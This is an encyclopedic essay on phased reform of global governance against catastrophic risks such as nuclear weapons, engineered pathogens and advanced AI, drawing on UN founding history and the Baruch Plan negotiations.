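# Reforming global governance in phases after a crisis: state sovereignty and shared catastrophic risk

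## Sovereignty, shared catastrophic risk and reform in phases

Phased reform of global governance is an approach to dangers that no state can protect itself from alone, such as nuclear war, engineered disease and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters want a world body whose decisions bind every state, but few expect governments to create one in a single step. They expect governments to start with summits and voluntary pledges, move on to treaties, and only later build or rebuild an institution with authority over its members. Many also expect a crisis to push governments to act.

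A shared catastrophic risk is a danger that could do severe harm worldwide and that one state's conduct can impose on all the others. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey that first appeared in 2019, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the loss of a tenth of the world's population. They found no central body with the power to foresee such risks or coordinate a response. They judged that international law covered nuclear weapons inadequately. The treaty against biological weapons had no system of verification (inspections, declarations, satellite observation or other ways for states to check that others keep an agreement), and no treaty covered the development of highly capable AI. The UN Security Council can issue orders that bind every UN member, but any one of its five permanent members can block a decision with a veto.

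Advocates of stronger global institutions often name state sovereignty as the main obstacle. The rival explanations are distrust, quarrels over who pays, and disagreement about the size of the danger.

### Four meanings of sovereignty

In arguments about world institutions, sovereignty usually means a state's right to decide what happens on its territory and to accept or refuse the rules that bind it. The word has other senses, and a world body would affect sovereignty in only some of them. The political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001) distinguished four senses in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*.

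International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which allows a state to sign treaties. The members of the European Union used it to sign the treaties that set up the European Court of Justice. Vattelian sovereignty, named after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is freedom from outside authority. The eastern European states of the Cold War had recognition but lacked this freedom, because the Soviet Union interfered deeply in their domestic institutions. Domestic sovereignty is a government's authority and control at home. Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had little of it in the 1990s, though other governments still recognised the state. Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border, and Krasner's example of a state without it is Somalia in the late 1990s. The review *Sovereignty Organized Hypocrisy* quotes a passage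 from his 1999 book that lists goods, people, capital, information and pollutants among the things to control. Pathogens and AI models also fall under this kind of sovereignty, since pathogens cross borders with people and AI models cross them as information.

A world body with binding powers would reduce states' Vattelian sovereignty, their autonomy from outside authority. It would leave their legal recognition intact and would depend on it, since only recognised states can sign the treaty that sets the body up. Krasner uses the word "contracting" for bargains in which rulers give up some of their state's autonomy on condition that the other signatories keep their side. States have breached this autonomy too often for it to be considered untouchable. By his account, every major peace treaty since 1648 breached it in some way, although stronger states forced some breaches on weaker ones.

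Sovereignty lets each state refuse to join a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), traced the weakness of international law to that option. States join treaties voluntarily, and no world government can tax or prosecute those that stay out. Barrett noted that even European Union members keep the right to leave, though the costs already sunk in integration make leaving less tempting.

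Reformers reply that a state guarding its Vattelian sovereignty may be losing interdependence sovereignty anyway. When Chinese authorities concealed the SARS outbreak, other governments kept every legal right over their borders, but the disease crossed them within weeks. An outside body with some authority over disease reporting might have restored some of those governments' control.

### The least careful state

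Barrett writes about global public goods, which are benefits, such as a stable climate, that reach every state whether or not it contributed, and that one state's enjoyment does not use up. Each state is tempted to free-ride by leaving the effort to others. How much damage this does depends on how the separate efforts combine. If q₁, q₂, …, qₙ are the efforts of n states, then for some goods the world gets the largest single effort, max(q₁, …, qₙ), as when American researchers developed polio vaccines that people everywhere used. For cuts in greenhouse gases, it gets the sum. For what economists call weakest-link goods, it gets only the smallest effort, min(q₁, …, qₙ). *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* illustrates this with an example from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, in which an island is ringed by dykes and the lowest dyke sets the protection of the whole island.

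Suppose three states score 9, 8 and 2 for care. All three then have a protection of 2, the lowest score. The state at 9 gains nothing by raising its own score to 10, and would do better to pay for improvements in the state at 2. Smallpox eradication worked the same way, because a single country that failed to eliminate the disease could have made the whole effort fail. According to Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, eradication took about $100 million of extra spending over some ten years and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year.

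The same arithmetic explains why some reformers want more than treaties. A treaty binds only the states that sign it and then ratify it through a domestic act, often a parliamentary vote. That may be enough to reduce a risk that depends on the total of what states do, but if the least careful state stays out, it does not reduce a risk that depends on that state alone. For this reason, Barrett thought a treaty might be the wrong instrument for weakest-link goods. The World Health Organization (WHO) offers a partial alternative, since its health regulations bind every member that does not explicitly reject them.

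Engineered pathogens come closest to the pattern. A pathogen released in one country can reach all the others, and Barrett classed defence against a bioterrorist attack as a weakest-link good. He also saw a perverse incentive for states to spend less on prevention and more on stockpiling vaccines for themselves, because each state gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of its prevention and cannot count on its neighbours to be as careful. The fit is still imperfect, because a state with good vaccines and hospitals will suffer less than one without them.

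Nuclear weapons are partly a weakest-link problem. The physical security of warheads and bomb material is only as good as the worst-guarded store, since a thief can choose that one. But the danger of nuclear war depends mostly on the few states that have the weapons and on the relations between them, and greater care by an unarmed state does little to lower it. *Why cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) has one chapter on weakest links and another on mutual restraint, or "agreeing what states ought not to do", and nuclear arsenals look more like a problem of restraint.

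*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written for the World Internet Conference by a Chinese-led group with international contributors, holds that single countries struggle to constrain AI through their own rules and that none can stay unaffected. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) likewise finds that states with comparatively robust rules remain exposed through cross-border data flows, shared infrastructure and supply chains. By contrast, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a few leading states and developers have disproportionate leverage, which may reduce cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers. If so, a careless state without advanced chips or leading laboratories cannot set the level of danger for everyone, at least from the most capable systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global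 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends coalitions over action by individual companies or countries, and a coalition can be much smaller than the whole world. If dangerous capabilities become cheaper to reproduce, or developers publish the models themselves, more states will matter and safety will depend more on the least careful of them.

### The three phases

Plans for phased reform differ in detail, but most of them can be laid out on the same scheme.

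| Phase | Usual instruments | What a state gives up | What is supposed to lead onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal initiative | Summits, declarations, expert panels, voluntary pledges | No legal freedom; some information, and some room to deny the problem | An agreed account of the danger, and officials who know each other well enough to draft a text |
| Treaty phase | Framework treaties, protocols, inspection agreements | Freedom of action on the matters it has ratified, and some secrecy | A record of kept promises, together with visible gaps that the treaty cannot close |
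| Institutional redesign | A new or rebuilt body that decides by vote | The right to refuse each new rule | This is the end point |

Informal initiatives require little of governments, which makes them easy to join but also weak. The UN measures on AI that the World Internet Conference lists are all of this type: an advisory body, General Assembly resolutions, a summit pact, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. A government can take part in all of them without changing anything at home. Reformers hope that the expert findings will narrow disagreement about the risk, and that public pledges will make it embarrassing to refuse a treaty containing the same commitments.

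The treaty phase often has its own steps. A framework treaty sets aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later agreements, usually called protocols, so that a state can join before it knows everything it may be asked to do. The state keeps the right to stay out of each protocol, and usually the right to withdraw altogether.

Institutional redesign requires a different kind of concession from states. In the earlier phases, a state consents to each rule that binds it. A supranational body can bind its members without each one's separate consent, even when some object. Signing more treaties therefore does not gradually create such a body, and successful treaties may even weaken the case for one, since governments can point to arrangements that already work. The UN Charter is a further barrier. Under Article 109, members can hold a review conference to propose changes to the Charter,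 but no change takes effect until all five permanent members of the Security Council ratify it, so each can protect its own veto.

### Why reformers count on a crisis

Historical institutionalists, who study how earlier choices about institutions limit later ones, call the moment when such barriers might give way a critical juncture. It is a short period in which the usual limits on choice loosen and decisions have effects that long outlast it. In ordinary times, officials and governments adapt to the existing rules and acquire reasons to defend them. A crisis can disrupt this because it may end an argument about whether the danger is real, and it shows voters the harm that inaction causes. The standard example is the founding of the United Nations during the Second World War.

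SARS shows the mechanism on a smaller scale. Before the outbreak, the International Health Regulations required states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report the new disease. WHO members revised the regulations afterwards. Barrett, in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, judged the new version much improved, though it still did not provide essentials such as the capacity to detect outbreaks.

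A crisis may lead to less reform than reformers expect. Krasner argues that the processes that entrench institutions are weaker between states than within a settled domestic system, so whatever governments build in an emergency may weaken once it has passed. A crisis that one state caused or concealed can also deepen the distrust that blocked agreement before. A mild crisis may persuade nobody, and it may take the very catastrophe the new body was meant to prevent to persuade every government.

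### Why small steps can hold where one large step fails

A crisis may lead states to negotiate without giving them any reason to trust one another. The usual argument for reforming in phases is that it requires less trust, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose two states agree to place a dangerous capability under joint control. If they transfer everything at once, a state that secretly holds back while the other complies gains 100, while a state that complies can expect continued cooperation worth 40. Each state therefore has an incentive to cheat and can see that the other does too, so the deal fails.

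If the two states instead divide the transfer into five equal steps and verify each one before starting the next, a state that cheats at any step gains 20, because only a fifth of the capability is exposed. The other state then discovers the breach and stops, so the cheating state loses the 40 that continued cooperation is worth. Since 20 is less than 40, both states keep to the agreement. In general, with a total temptation G, a value of continued cooperation V and n equal steps, the agreement holds if G/n < V. Here n must exceed 2.5, so the transfer needs at least three steps.

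The result depends on some conditions that are easy to overlook:

- Inspectors must catch a breach often enough. If they catch it with probability p, cheating costs an expected 40p, and 20 is less than 40p only when p is above one half.
- Inspectors must also catch it in time. If they report only after the fifth step, a state can cheat at all five, and the temptation is back at 100.
- The 40 must still lie ahead at every step, including the last. Suppose it arrives in five instalments of 8, one per step. At the fifth step a state compares 20 with 8 and cheats. The other foresees this and will not take the fifth step, which makes the fourth step the last one, and the same reasoning runs back to the first.

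The example also involves only two states. A threat deters cheating if it is severe enough to outweigh the gains from cheating and if the state making it would really carry it out. Barrett, in the chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, argued that two states can often meet both conditions, because neither wants to keep cooperating alone. The threat is weaker among many states, because ending cooperation would hurt all the others as well as the offender. He cited the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which other countries implemented even after the United States declined to join.

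Club de Madrid's *Governing Global Public Goods* (2026), a policy brief from a forum of former heads of state and government, objects more broadly to all this checking, arguing that cooperation "that must be policed at every step cannot be sustained". The brief says cooperation needs trust from the start, whereas in the stepwise argument verified steps can partly replace it. The calculation cannot settle that dispute, because it leaves out the cost of inspections and the resentment they may cause.

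It does, however, show when steps stop helping. Suppose that what a state hides at a single step is enough to give it the whole advantage. Splitting the transfer into steps then no longer reduces the gain from cheating. The state gains 100 at that step, and the other state may be unable to punish it afterwards. Since 100 is again more than 40, the agreement fails at that step, however many harmless steps came before.

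With nuclear weapons, this problem arises mainly near the end of disarmament. A dozen hidden warheads change little between states that each have hundreds, but they could change a great deal between states thought to have none. Large reductions can therefore go ahead in steps, but the last step to zero may not. A single breach of a ban on engineered pathogens could be catastrophic, but it is less clear that the cheat would gain, since the disease could return to the country that released it. Advanced AI is the strongest candidate for a decisive breach, and also the most disputed. Blomquist and colleagues mention that advanced systems could be capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If that process were fast, a state that concealed one large training run might gain a lead that nobody could close. If rivals could catch up within months, the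 breach would be worth closer to 20 than to 100. In the fast case, inspectors would have to find the hidden run before it finished, because a later penalty would not undo the lead.

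## How the United Nations was founded in steps, 1941 to 1945

The founding of the United Nations, the usual example of reform prompted by a crisis, took a little over four years. Four governments planned the organisation during the Second World War, about fifty negotiated its Charter, and the Charter came into force within two months of Japan's surrender. The work began with a non-binding statement of aims and ended in a treaty that let a council of eleven states give orders to other members.

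### The League of Nations as a warning

The UN's founders had the failure of the League of Nations in mind. The League, which began work in 1920, let almost any state block almost any decision, because its Covenant required the agreement of all members present. James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, counts up to 15 vetoes in the League's Council and 58 in its Assembly. Yet under Article X of the Covenant, members promised to defend one another's territory and independence against outside attack. Critics in the US Senate feared that this would take decisions about war away from Congress. Thirty-five Republican senators offered to support the treaty containing the Covenant if a statement made clear that Congress could withdraw the country from the League. President Woodrow Wilson refused, and the treaty fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

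The League's duties therefore alarmed nationalists, while its procedure prevented action. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, vetoed a resolution against itself, and later left the League. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League recommended sanctions but no military action. It did expel the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland, and Stalin later cited the expulsion to justify his demand for a broad veto.

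According to James, wartime leaders saw four defects in the League: too many vetoes, no way to command a military response, the absence of the United States and the resentment of an expelled power. The remedies conflicted, because a council with fewer vetoes and its own armed force would be stronger but harder for the US Senate and the Soviet government to accept. The planners decided to take the veto away from most states and keep it for the great powers.

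### From a joint statement to a charter

| Step | Who took part | What it committed them to | What they postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Charter, August 1941 | US President Franklin Roosevelt and British Prime Minister Winston Churchill | Nothing in law; a joint statement of aims | Any description of the "permanent system of general security" it mentioned |
| Declaration by United Nations, January 1942 | 26 governments at first, others later | A wartime pledge to fight the Axis and make no separate peace | The whole design of a post-war organisation |
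| Moscow Declaration, October 1943 | United States, Britain, Soviet Union, China | A public promise to found a general organisation of sovereign, equal states | Its organs, powers and voting rules |
| Dumbarton Oaks, August to October 1944 | Officials of the same four | Nothing in law; draft proposals for governments | Voting in the Security Council, the first members, trusteeship over colonies |
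| Yalta, February 1945 | Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin | A political agreement on the voting formula | The exact reach of the formula, and the final text |
| San Francisco, April to June 1945 | About fifty delegations | The Charter, binding on the states that ratified it | Agreements on armed forces, arms regulation, a review of the Charter |

American officials planned some of this phasing in advance. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, Conferences at Washington and Quebec, 1943* (1943) includes drafts from August 1943 of a four-power declaration and of a protocol to cover "the War and Transition Periods". Roosevelt also sought support at home. Both houses of Congress passed resolutions in favour of an international organisation in the autumn of 1943, and he later put prominent Republicans on the delegation to San Francisco, whereas Wilson had taken only minor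 Republicans to Paris.

At each step the governments agreed on what they could and left the harder questions to their leaders or to later meetings. Edward Stettinius led the American group at Dumbarton Oaks, a Washington estate where the Soviet and Chinese delegations met the others in separate rounds because Moscow was not yet at war with Japan. His *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius) to President Roosevelt* (1944) listed five matters still open after a month of talks, including voting in the Council, how to treat states' domestic affairs and how to amend the Charter. He worried that delay would give isolationists time to organise, but recommended adjourning, publishing what the governments had agreed and leaving the question of voting to their leaders.

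The sequence fits the three-phase scheme only in part. The declarations of 1941 to 1943 were informal initiatives, although the signatories of the 1942 declaration were already fighting a war together. There was no separate treaty phase in which states could test whether the others kept their word, because the same treaty, the Charter, also created the new institution. Governments moved from one step to the next because they wanted the organisation in place before the war ended. The planners set the San Francisco conference for April 1945 because they feared that once peace came, countries would lose interest and turn to rebuilding their own cities.

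### Who wanted the veto

American planners had considered a veto months before Soviet negotiators reached Washington, although some advocates of reform describe it as a concession that Stalin extracted from reluctant allies. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt* (1943), Cordell Hull submitted a plan for a council with four permanent members. Under the plan's two options for enforcement decisions, either all four or three of the four would have to agree. Any change in the council's membership would require the agreement of all four. Roosevelt approved the plan in general terms in February 1944.

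Hull's plan did, however, bar any state from voting on a dispute in which it was directly involved, and the Soviet government rejected this rule. *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius)* describes how Roosevelt defended it to the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko. Roosevelt said that husbands and wives in trouble could state their case but never vote on it. Six days after Roosevelt cabled the same argument to Moscow, Stalin (1944), in *Marshal Stalin to President Roosevelt*, insisted on unanimity on all questions, including those that directly concerned one of the four powers. He complained of "absurd prejudices" against the Soviet Union. He had some reason to expect hostile majorities, since the United States and Britain would have many friends on the Council and his government almost none.

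Meanwhile, American officials were finding their own reasons to want a wider veto. *Revisionism and the Security Council Veto* (Nelson, 1974) records the arguments inside the American group in September 1944. These included that the Senate would probably never accept a limit on the American vote in a case involving the United States, and that a break with Moscow might delay Soviet entry into the war against Japan. On 13 September negotiators drafted a compromise, for which both British and American participants later claimed credit. A great power involved in a dispute would be unable to vote on its peaceful settlement but could still vote on sanctions or force. By mid-November the American draft had extended the veto to most matters without another voting rule.

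In October the State Department official Alger Hiss, in *The Special Assistant to the Director of the Office of Special Political Affairs*, circulated a draft paper recommending the same division between peaceful settlement and enforcement. One advantage he named was that nobody could use American forces without American consent. He also reported that the British, who had opposed letting a party to a dispute vote, now appeared to share the Soviet view. If the compromise failed, he recommended accepting an unlimited veto as an openly temporary measure, perhaps for a fixed number of years. The Soviets accepted the compromise at Yalta, so the Americans did not need the fallback, and the veto in the Charter has no expiry date.

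James concludes that the veto came from several sources, rejecting both the story about Stalin and a journalist's claim that it was mainly an American invention. Harry Truman, who became president when Roosevelt died in April 1945, later wrote that all his experts had favoured the veto and that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement without it. Truman was defending his own treaty, but the Senate's earlier refusal to join the League of Nations supports his claim. The American motive was sovereignty, in the sense of control over the country's own troops. Stalin's motive was closer to distrust, because he expected the other members to outvote him. The Council also faced a practical limit under any voting rule, because it could not use force against a great power without starting a major war.

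### The challenge at San Francisco

The smaller states had no part in the Yalta bargain, and at San Francisco many objected that the veto contradicted the equality of states that the great powers had proclaimed. Forde and Evatt (1945) reported in a cable home, *Forde and Evatt to Chifley*, that New Zealand had asked the four sponsoring governments to explain exactly which decisions the veto covered. Only Britain answered, and the smaller states then submitted 23 written questions. Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, would accept a great-power veto over the use of force, since the great powers would do the fighting, but not over attempts to settle disputes by talking.

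The questions exposed a split among the great powers. On 1 June the Soviet government claimed a veto even over whether the Council could discuss a dispute. Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins raised this with Stalin in Moscow five days later, and Stalin gave way at once. The great powers conceded nothing more. The American senator Tom Connally ripped up a copy of the draft in front of the delegates and told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they could also say they had torn up the Charter. The committee approved the voting formula by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions, so more than a third of those present did not support it.

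The principle of a veto was more settled than the number of states that would hold one. France first signalled that it would not take a permanent seat, then changed its mind, partly to keep the Council out of its colonial affairs. For a time, Roosevelt had wanted Brazil to have a permanent seat. James thinks only the vetoes of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were necessary for the organisation to exist.

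The US Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2 on 28 July 1945. It came into force on 24 October, after all five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it.

### Domestic affairs and binding orders

Article 2(7) of the Charter protects state sovereignty by barring the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. Members need not submit such matters to the UN for settlement. Some smaller states wanted this protection as well as the great powers. Evatt, the most persistent critic of the veto, pressed for a strong version of the clause, partly to shield Australia's restrictive immigration policy from outside scrutiny.

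The clause ends with an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The Security Council must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order economic and diplomatic sanctions or authorise force, and Article 25 obliges members to carry out its decisions. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council judges each case. Together First, a network of campaigners, identifies Chapter VII resolutions as the only area of clear legal coercion in the international system in *How to save the world*, its study of earlier reform efforts.

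For most states, then, the Council is already a supranational body, though only in matters of peace and security. The United Nations' *Article 27* originally required seven of the Council's eleven votes for a substantive decision, including those of all five permanent members. It now requires nine of fifteen, with the same condition. The other 188 UN members can therefore be bound by an order they opposed, while a permanent member can veto any enforcement measure against itself. In practice, a permanent member that abstains or stays away does not block a decision, which is why the Council could act on Korea in 1950 during a Soviet boycott.

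The founders also left part of the enforcement system for later. Under Article 43, members were to make special agreements placing armed forces at the Council's disposal. While the Senate was debating the Charter, Truman sent a message on how Congress would approve these agreements (Congressional Record, 1945), but governments never concluded any. The Council can authorise willing states to fight, but it has no standing force. Hull's 1943 plan had likewise left the regulation of national armaments to a later general agreement, which UN members never made either.

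### How members can change the Charter

Article 108 covers individual amendments, and Article 109 covers a conference to review the Charter as a whole. The vote counts below are based on the current 193 members.

| Step | Votes needed | Does the veto apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt an amendment in the General Assembly (Article 108) | Two thirds of all members, or 129 | No |
| Call a review conference (Article 109) | Two thirds of the Assembly's members, or 129, and any nine of the Security Council's fifteen | No |
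| Recommend a change at the conference | Two thirds of the conference | No |
| Bring a change into force by either route | Ratification by two thirds of UN members, or 129, including all five permanent members | Yes |

A review conference could go ahead even if all five permanent members opposed it, because the Council's ten elected members can supply the nine votes needed. The conference could adopt a proposal to abolish the veto, but any permanent member could still block the proposal by declining to ratify it.

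An amendment that clears every stage binds all members, including those that voted against it. However, the San Francisco conference adopted a declaration that a member could withdraw if an amendment changed its rights and duties in a way it could not accept. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) note in *Some Immediate Steps Forward* that the declaration also lets members withdraw if an amendment wins the necessary majority but is not ratified.

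Members have amended the Charter three times. The first amendments, which the General Assembly adopted in 1963 and which took effect in 1965, enlarged the Security Council from 11 to 15 members and the Economic and Social Council from 18 to 27. They also raised the majority needed in the Security Council from seven votes to nine. To match, a 1968 amendment to Article 109 raised the number of Security Council votes needed to call a review conference from seven to nine. The third, which took effect in 1973, doubled the Economic and Social Council to 54 members.

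Lopez-Claros and colleagues point out that in two of the three cases, the permanent members accepted the change only after the Assembly had voted for it. In 1963 the Soviet Union and France voted against enlarging the Security Council, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four ratified the change within two years. A permanent member's first refusal may therefore not be final. But these amendments added seats for other states without changing the five permanent members' own seats or vetoes, so they are weak evidence that any of the five would give up its veto.

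Attempts to limit the veto without amending the Charter have been no more successful. In April 1949 the General Assembly asked the permanent members to agree on when they would refrain from using it. The five met that October and reported that they had failed to agree, because the Soviet Union alone did not support the resolution. By then the Soviet Union was often in the minority, which helps explain why many people later remembered the veto as Stalin's idea alone.

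The smaller states had won one concession on timing. If no review conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, a proposal to hold one would automatically go on that session's agenda, and a simple majority of the Assembly with any seven Council members could approve it. In November 1955 the Assembly decided that a conference should take place "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to advise on the date. The Security Council agreed in December. The Soviet Union voted against, but its vote did not count as a veto. The committee never settled on a date, and no review conference has met, though campaigners are again asking for one.

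### What another crisis might lack

In 1945 the great powers were still fighting a war as allies, and each stood to lose something if the talks failed. Before recommending an adjournment at Dumbarton Oaks, Stettinius's group considered whether adjourning would harm military cooperation with the Soviet Union. A pandemic or a nuclear accident would threaten many countries without making them allies. Even the wartime alliance barely lasted long enough to complete the Charter, as its members were already quarrelling over the future government of Poland.

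The defeated states also had no say. The Allies agreed at Yalta to invite only states that had declared war on the Axis by 1 March 1945, although Argentina was admitted after declaring war late that month. Germany and Japan, which the founders blamed for the crisis, could not obstruct the creation of the United Nations. After a future disaster, the state that others blame might be a permanent member of the Security Council, able to block any change to the Charter.

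The United States ended the war with its cities and factories intact and by far the largest economy in the world. Connally argued that his country should keep a veto because it would have to supply most of the resources and manpower. One government could thus offer much of what was needed and, in return, largely set the terms. No state has that position today, and the number of governments taking part has almost quadrupled, because much of Asia and Africa was still under colonial rule in 1945.

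A worse catastrophe would not necessarily produce a better institution. Lopez-Claros and colleagues, who favour far-reaching reform, think it would be "immeasurably more difficult" to build one after a social collapse, when governments would have little money and many urgent needs. They also think a series of smaller crises could lead to gradual improvements.

The UN Charter reflected lessons from the war that was ending. Delegates signed it on 26 June 1945, about six weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, and nothing in it deals with nuclear weapons. Governments had to address them separately, starting with the 1946 American proposal known as the Baruch Plan.

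## Nuclear weapons: from the Baruch Plan to inspections by consent

On 24 January 1946, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly created the twelve-state UN Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and keeping atomic energy peaceful. The Assembly wanted the Commission to proceed in "separate stages", each building the confidence needed for the next. The United States and the Soviet Union then proposed plans with their steps in opposite orders, and neither plan became a treaty. Today's system grew from the more modest idea that states would keep their own nuclear industries and agree to let inspectors check them.

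### An international owner for dangerous work

The American plan began as a study for the State Department, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, oversaw the study, and consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer worked out the proposals.

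The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do its own research. They rejected a promise not to build bombs, backed by inspectors, because states that ran their own uranium mines and plutonium plants would still be rivals in the most dangerous parts of the industry. They also thought an agency that only policed states would struggle to recruit good scientists and keep up with the technology.

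International ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. Any national uranium mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, so an inspector who found one would not have to work out what the uranium was for, as they would under an ordinary ban. The consultants thought a state might hide a single site but could not hide the whole chain of work from mine to bomb.

States and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which scientists at the time believed nobody could use in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these negotiations, that such denaturing is not technically possible. Safe work was therefore harder to separate from dangerous work than the consultants supposed.

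The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, since it could never defend them against a host state's army. If one state seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs and would not be at a disadvantage.

States would have lost the right to mine uranium on their own soil, a large concession of sovereignty. The consultants were more cautious about searches. If the Authority suspected a secret plant, it might have to take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the state to admit inspectors. The consultants thought this procedure would affect sovereignty little enough to be practical.

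On timing, the consultants required only that control of raw materials come first, because nothing else would work without it. They left the rest of the schedule to negotiation, including when the United States would give up its bombs. They reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed midway, the country would still have its plants and be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

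### Baruch and the veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and made changes. He left more room for private companies in mining and made punishment central. His speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. Under his plan, no state could use its Security Council veto to escape the penalties.

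Baruch's reason was the need to act quickly. He estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but perhaps only twelve months if it seized one of the Authority's plants, which left little time for debate. He dismissed the likely objection about sovereignty in advance, calling "narrow sovereignty" the current phrase for "yesterday's isolation".

The speech won applause, but Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic". Several prominent Americans, including Acheson, thought the clause pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond only by threatening or starting a war, and a veto in the Security Council would not stop them. On this view, Baruch was asking Stalin for a concession that Stalin was sure to refuse and that would have added little to anyone's safety.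 Baruch also made it harder to compromise later by stressing the veto so much in public.

### Control first or disarmament first

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko presented a draft treaty that reversed the order of Baruch's plan. Countries would ban and destroy atomic bombs first, then set up international controls.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | States adopt a charter for the Authority, which surveys and takes control of uranium and thorium | States ratify a ban on making, storing and using atomic weapons |
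| Next | The Authority takes over dangerous plants in agreed stages, with penalties in force | States destroy all their bombs within three months and pass laws against violations within six |
| Last | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | International supervision makes sure that states keep to the ban |
| Response to a breach | Punishment that no state can veto | National penalties, and Security Council sanctions subject to the veto |

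Baruch argued that control had to come before a ban, because earlier treaties that merely renounced a weapon had failed and nobody would trust another. Gromyko argued the opposite in a debate recorded in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He said that control needed a purpose and that its only purpose here was to enforce a ban, so the ban had to come first. He answered the objection that a state might break a ban without controls by saying that the same was true of every treaty. His reply did not address the advantage that a few hidden bombs would give a state once its rival had destroyed all of its own.

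Each government proposed an order of steps that protected its own position. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, told Truman that Moscow's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States should keep making bombs through most of the process. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would lose its whole arsenal in three months, before any inspector could tell whether a Soviet bomb programme existed.

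Dividing the agreement into steps helped little, because the American and Soviet plans each put most of the risk on the other side. Wallace blamed Baruch for the order of steps in the American plan, but the survey of raw materials came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, whose drafters had considered it technically necessary. The order made technical sense but could still be unacceptable to the Soviet government, which had only its secrets to bargain with.

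A fairer sequence would have been hard to design. In November 1945 the science adviser Vannevar Bush had proposed sharing basic science first, then starting inspections with a gradual exchange of information. Like the Baruch Plan, his proposal left American bombs until the end, when they would be converted to peaceful use. Zaidi and Dafoe also identify a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to assure Washington that there was no secret Soviet programme would also have shown the US Air Force where to strike.

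### The vote of December 1946

The Soviet position moved toward accepting inspection during the autumn. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko had told a committee of the commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that it looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from Stalin's files, shows that on 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies working within the framework of the Security Council.

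By the end of the year, the two sides agreed that there should be inspectors and that no state should be able to veto their daily work. They still disagreed about punishment and which step came first. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss's *New York Herald Tribune* report, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946), called the vote a triumph for the American plan. Gromyko told the commission that removing the veto over sanctions contradicted the UN Charter. He also asked again for an early treaty banning the weapons, whereas the majority wanted to include the ban in a single treaty on control.

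The commission could only make recommendations, and its report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block any decision. The Council asked for a second report in March 1947. OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US Department of Energy history of the bomb, calls the plan "a dead letter" by then, although talks continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly dissolved the commission in 1952.

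### Could either side have accepted?

Most of the evidence suggests that the Soviet Union would not have given up its pursuit of the bomb. Stalin had started a crash programme to build one in August 1945, and nothing in the cables suggests that he meant to stop it. The historian David Holloway's account for the Wilson Center suggests that Stalin wanted to appear reasonable while denying the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American one. This is a late recollection, but it fits what the Soviet government was doing at the time.

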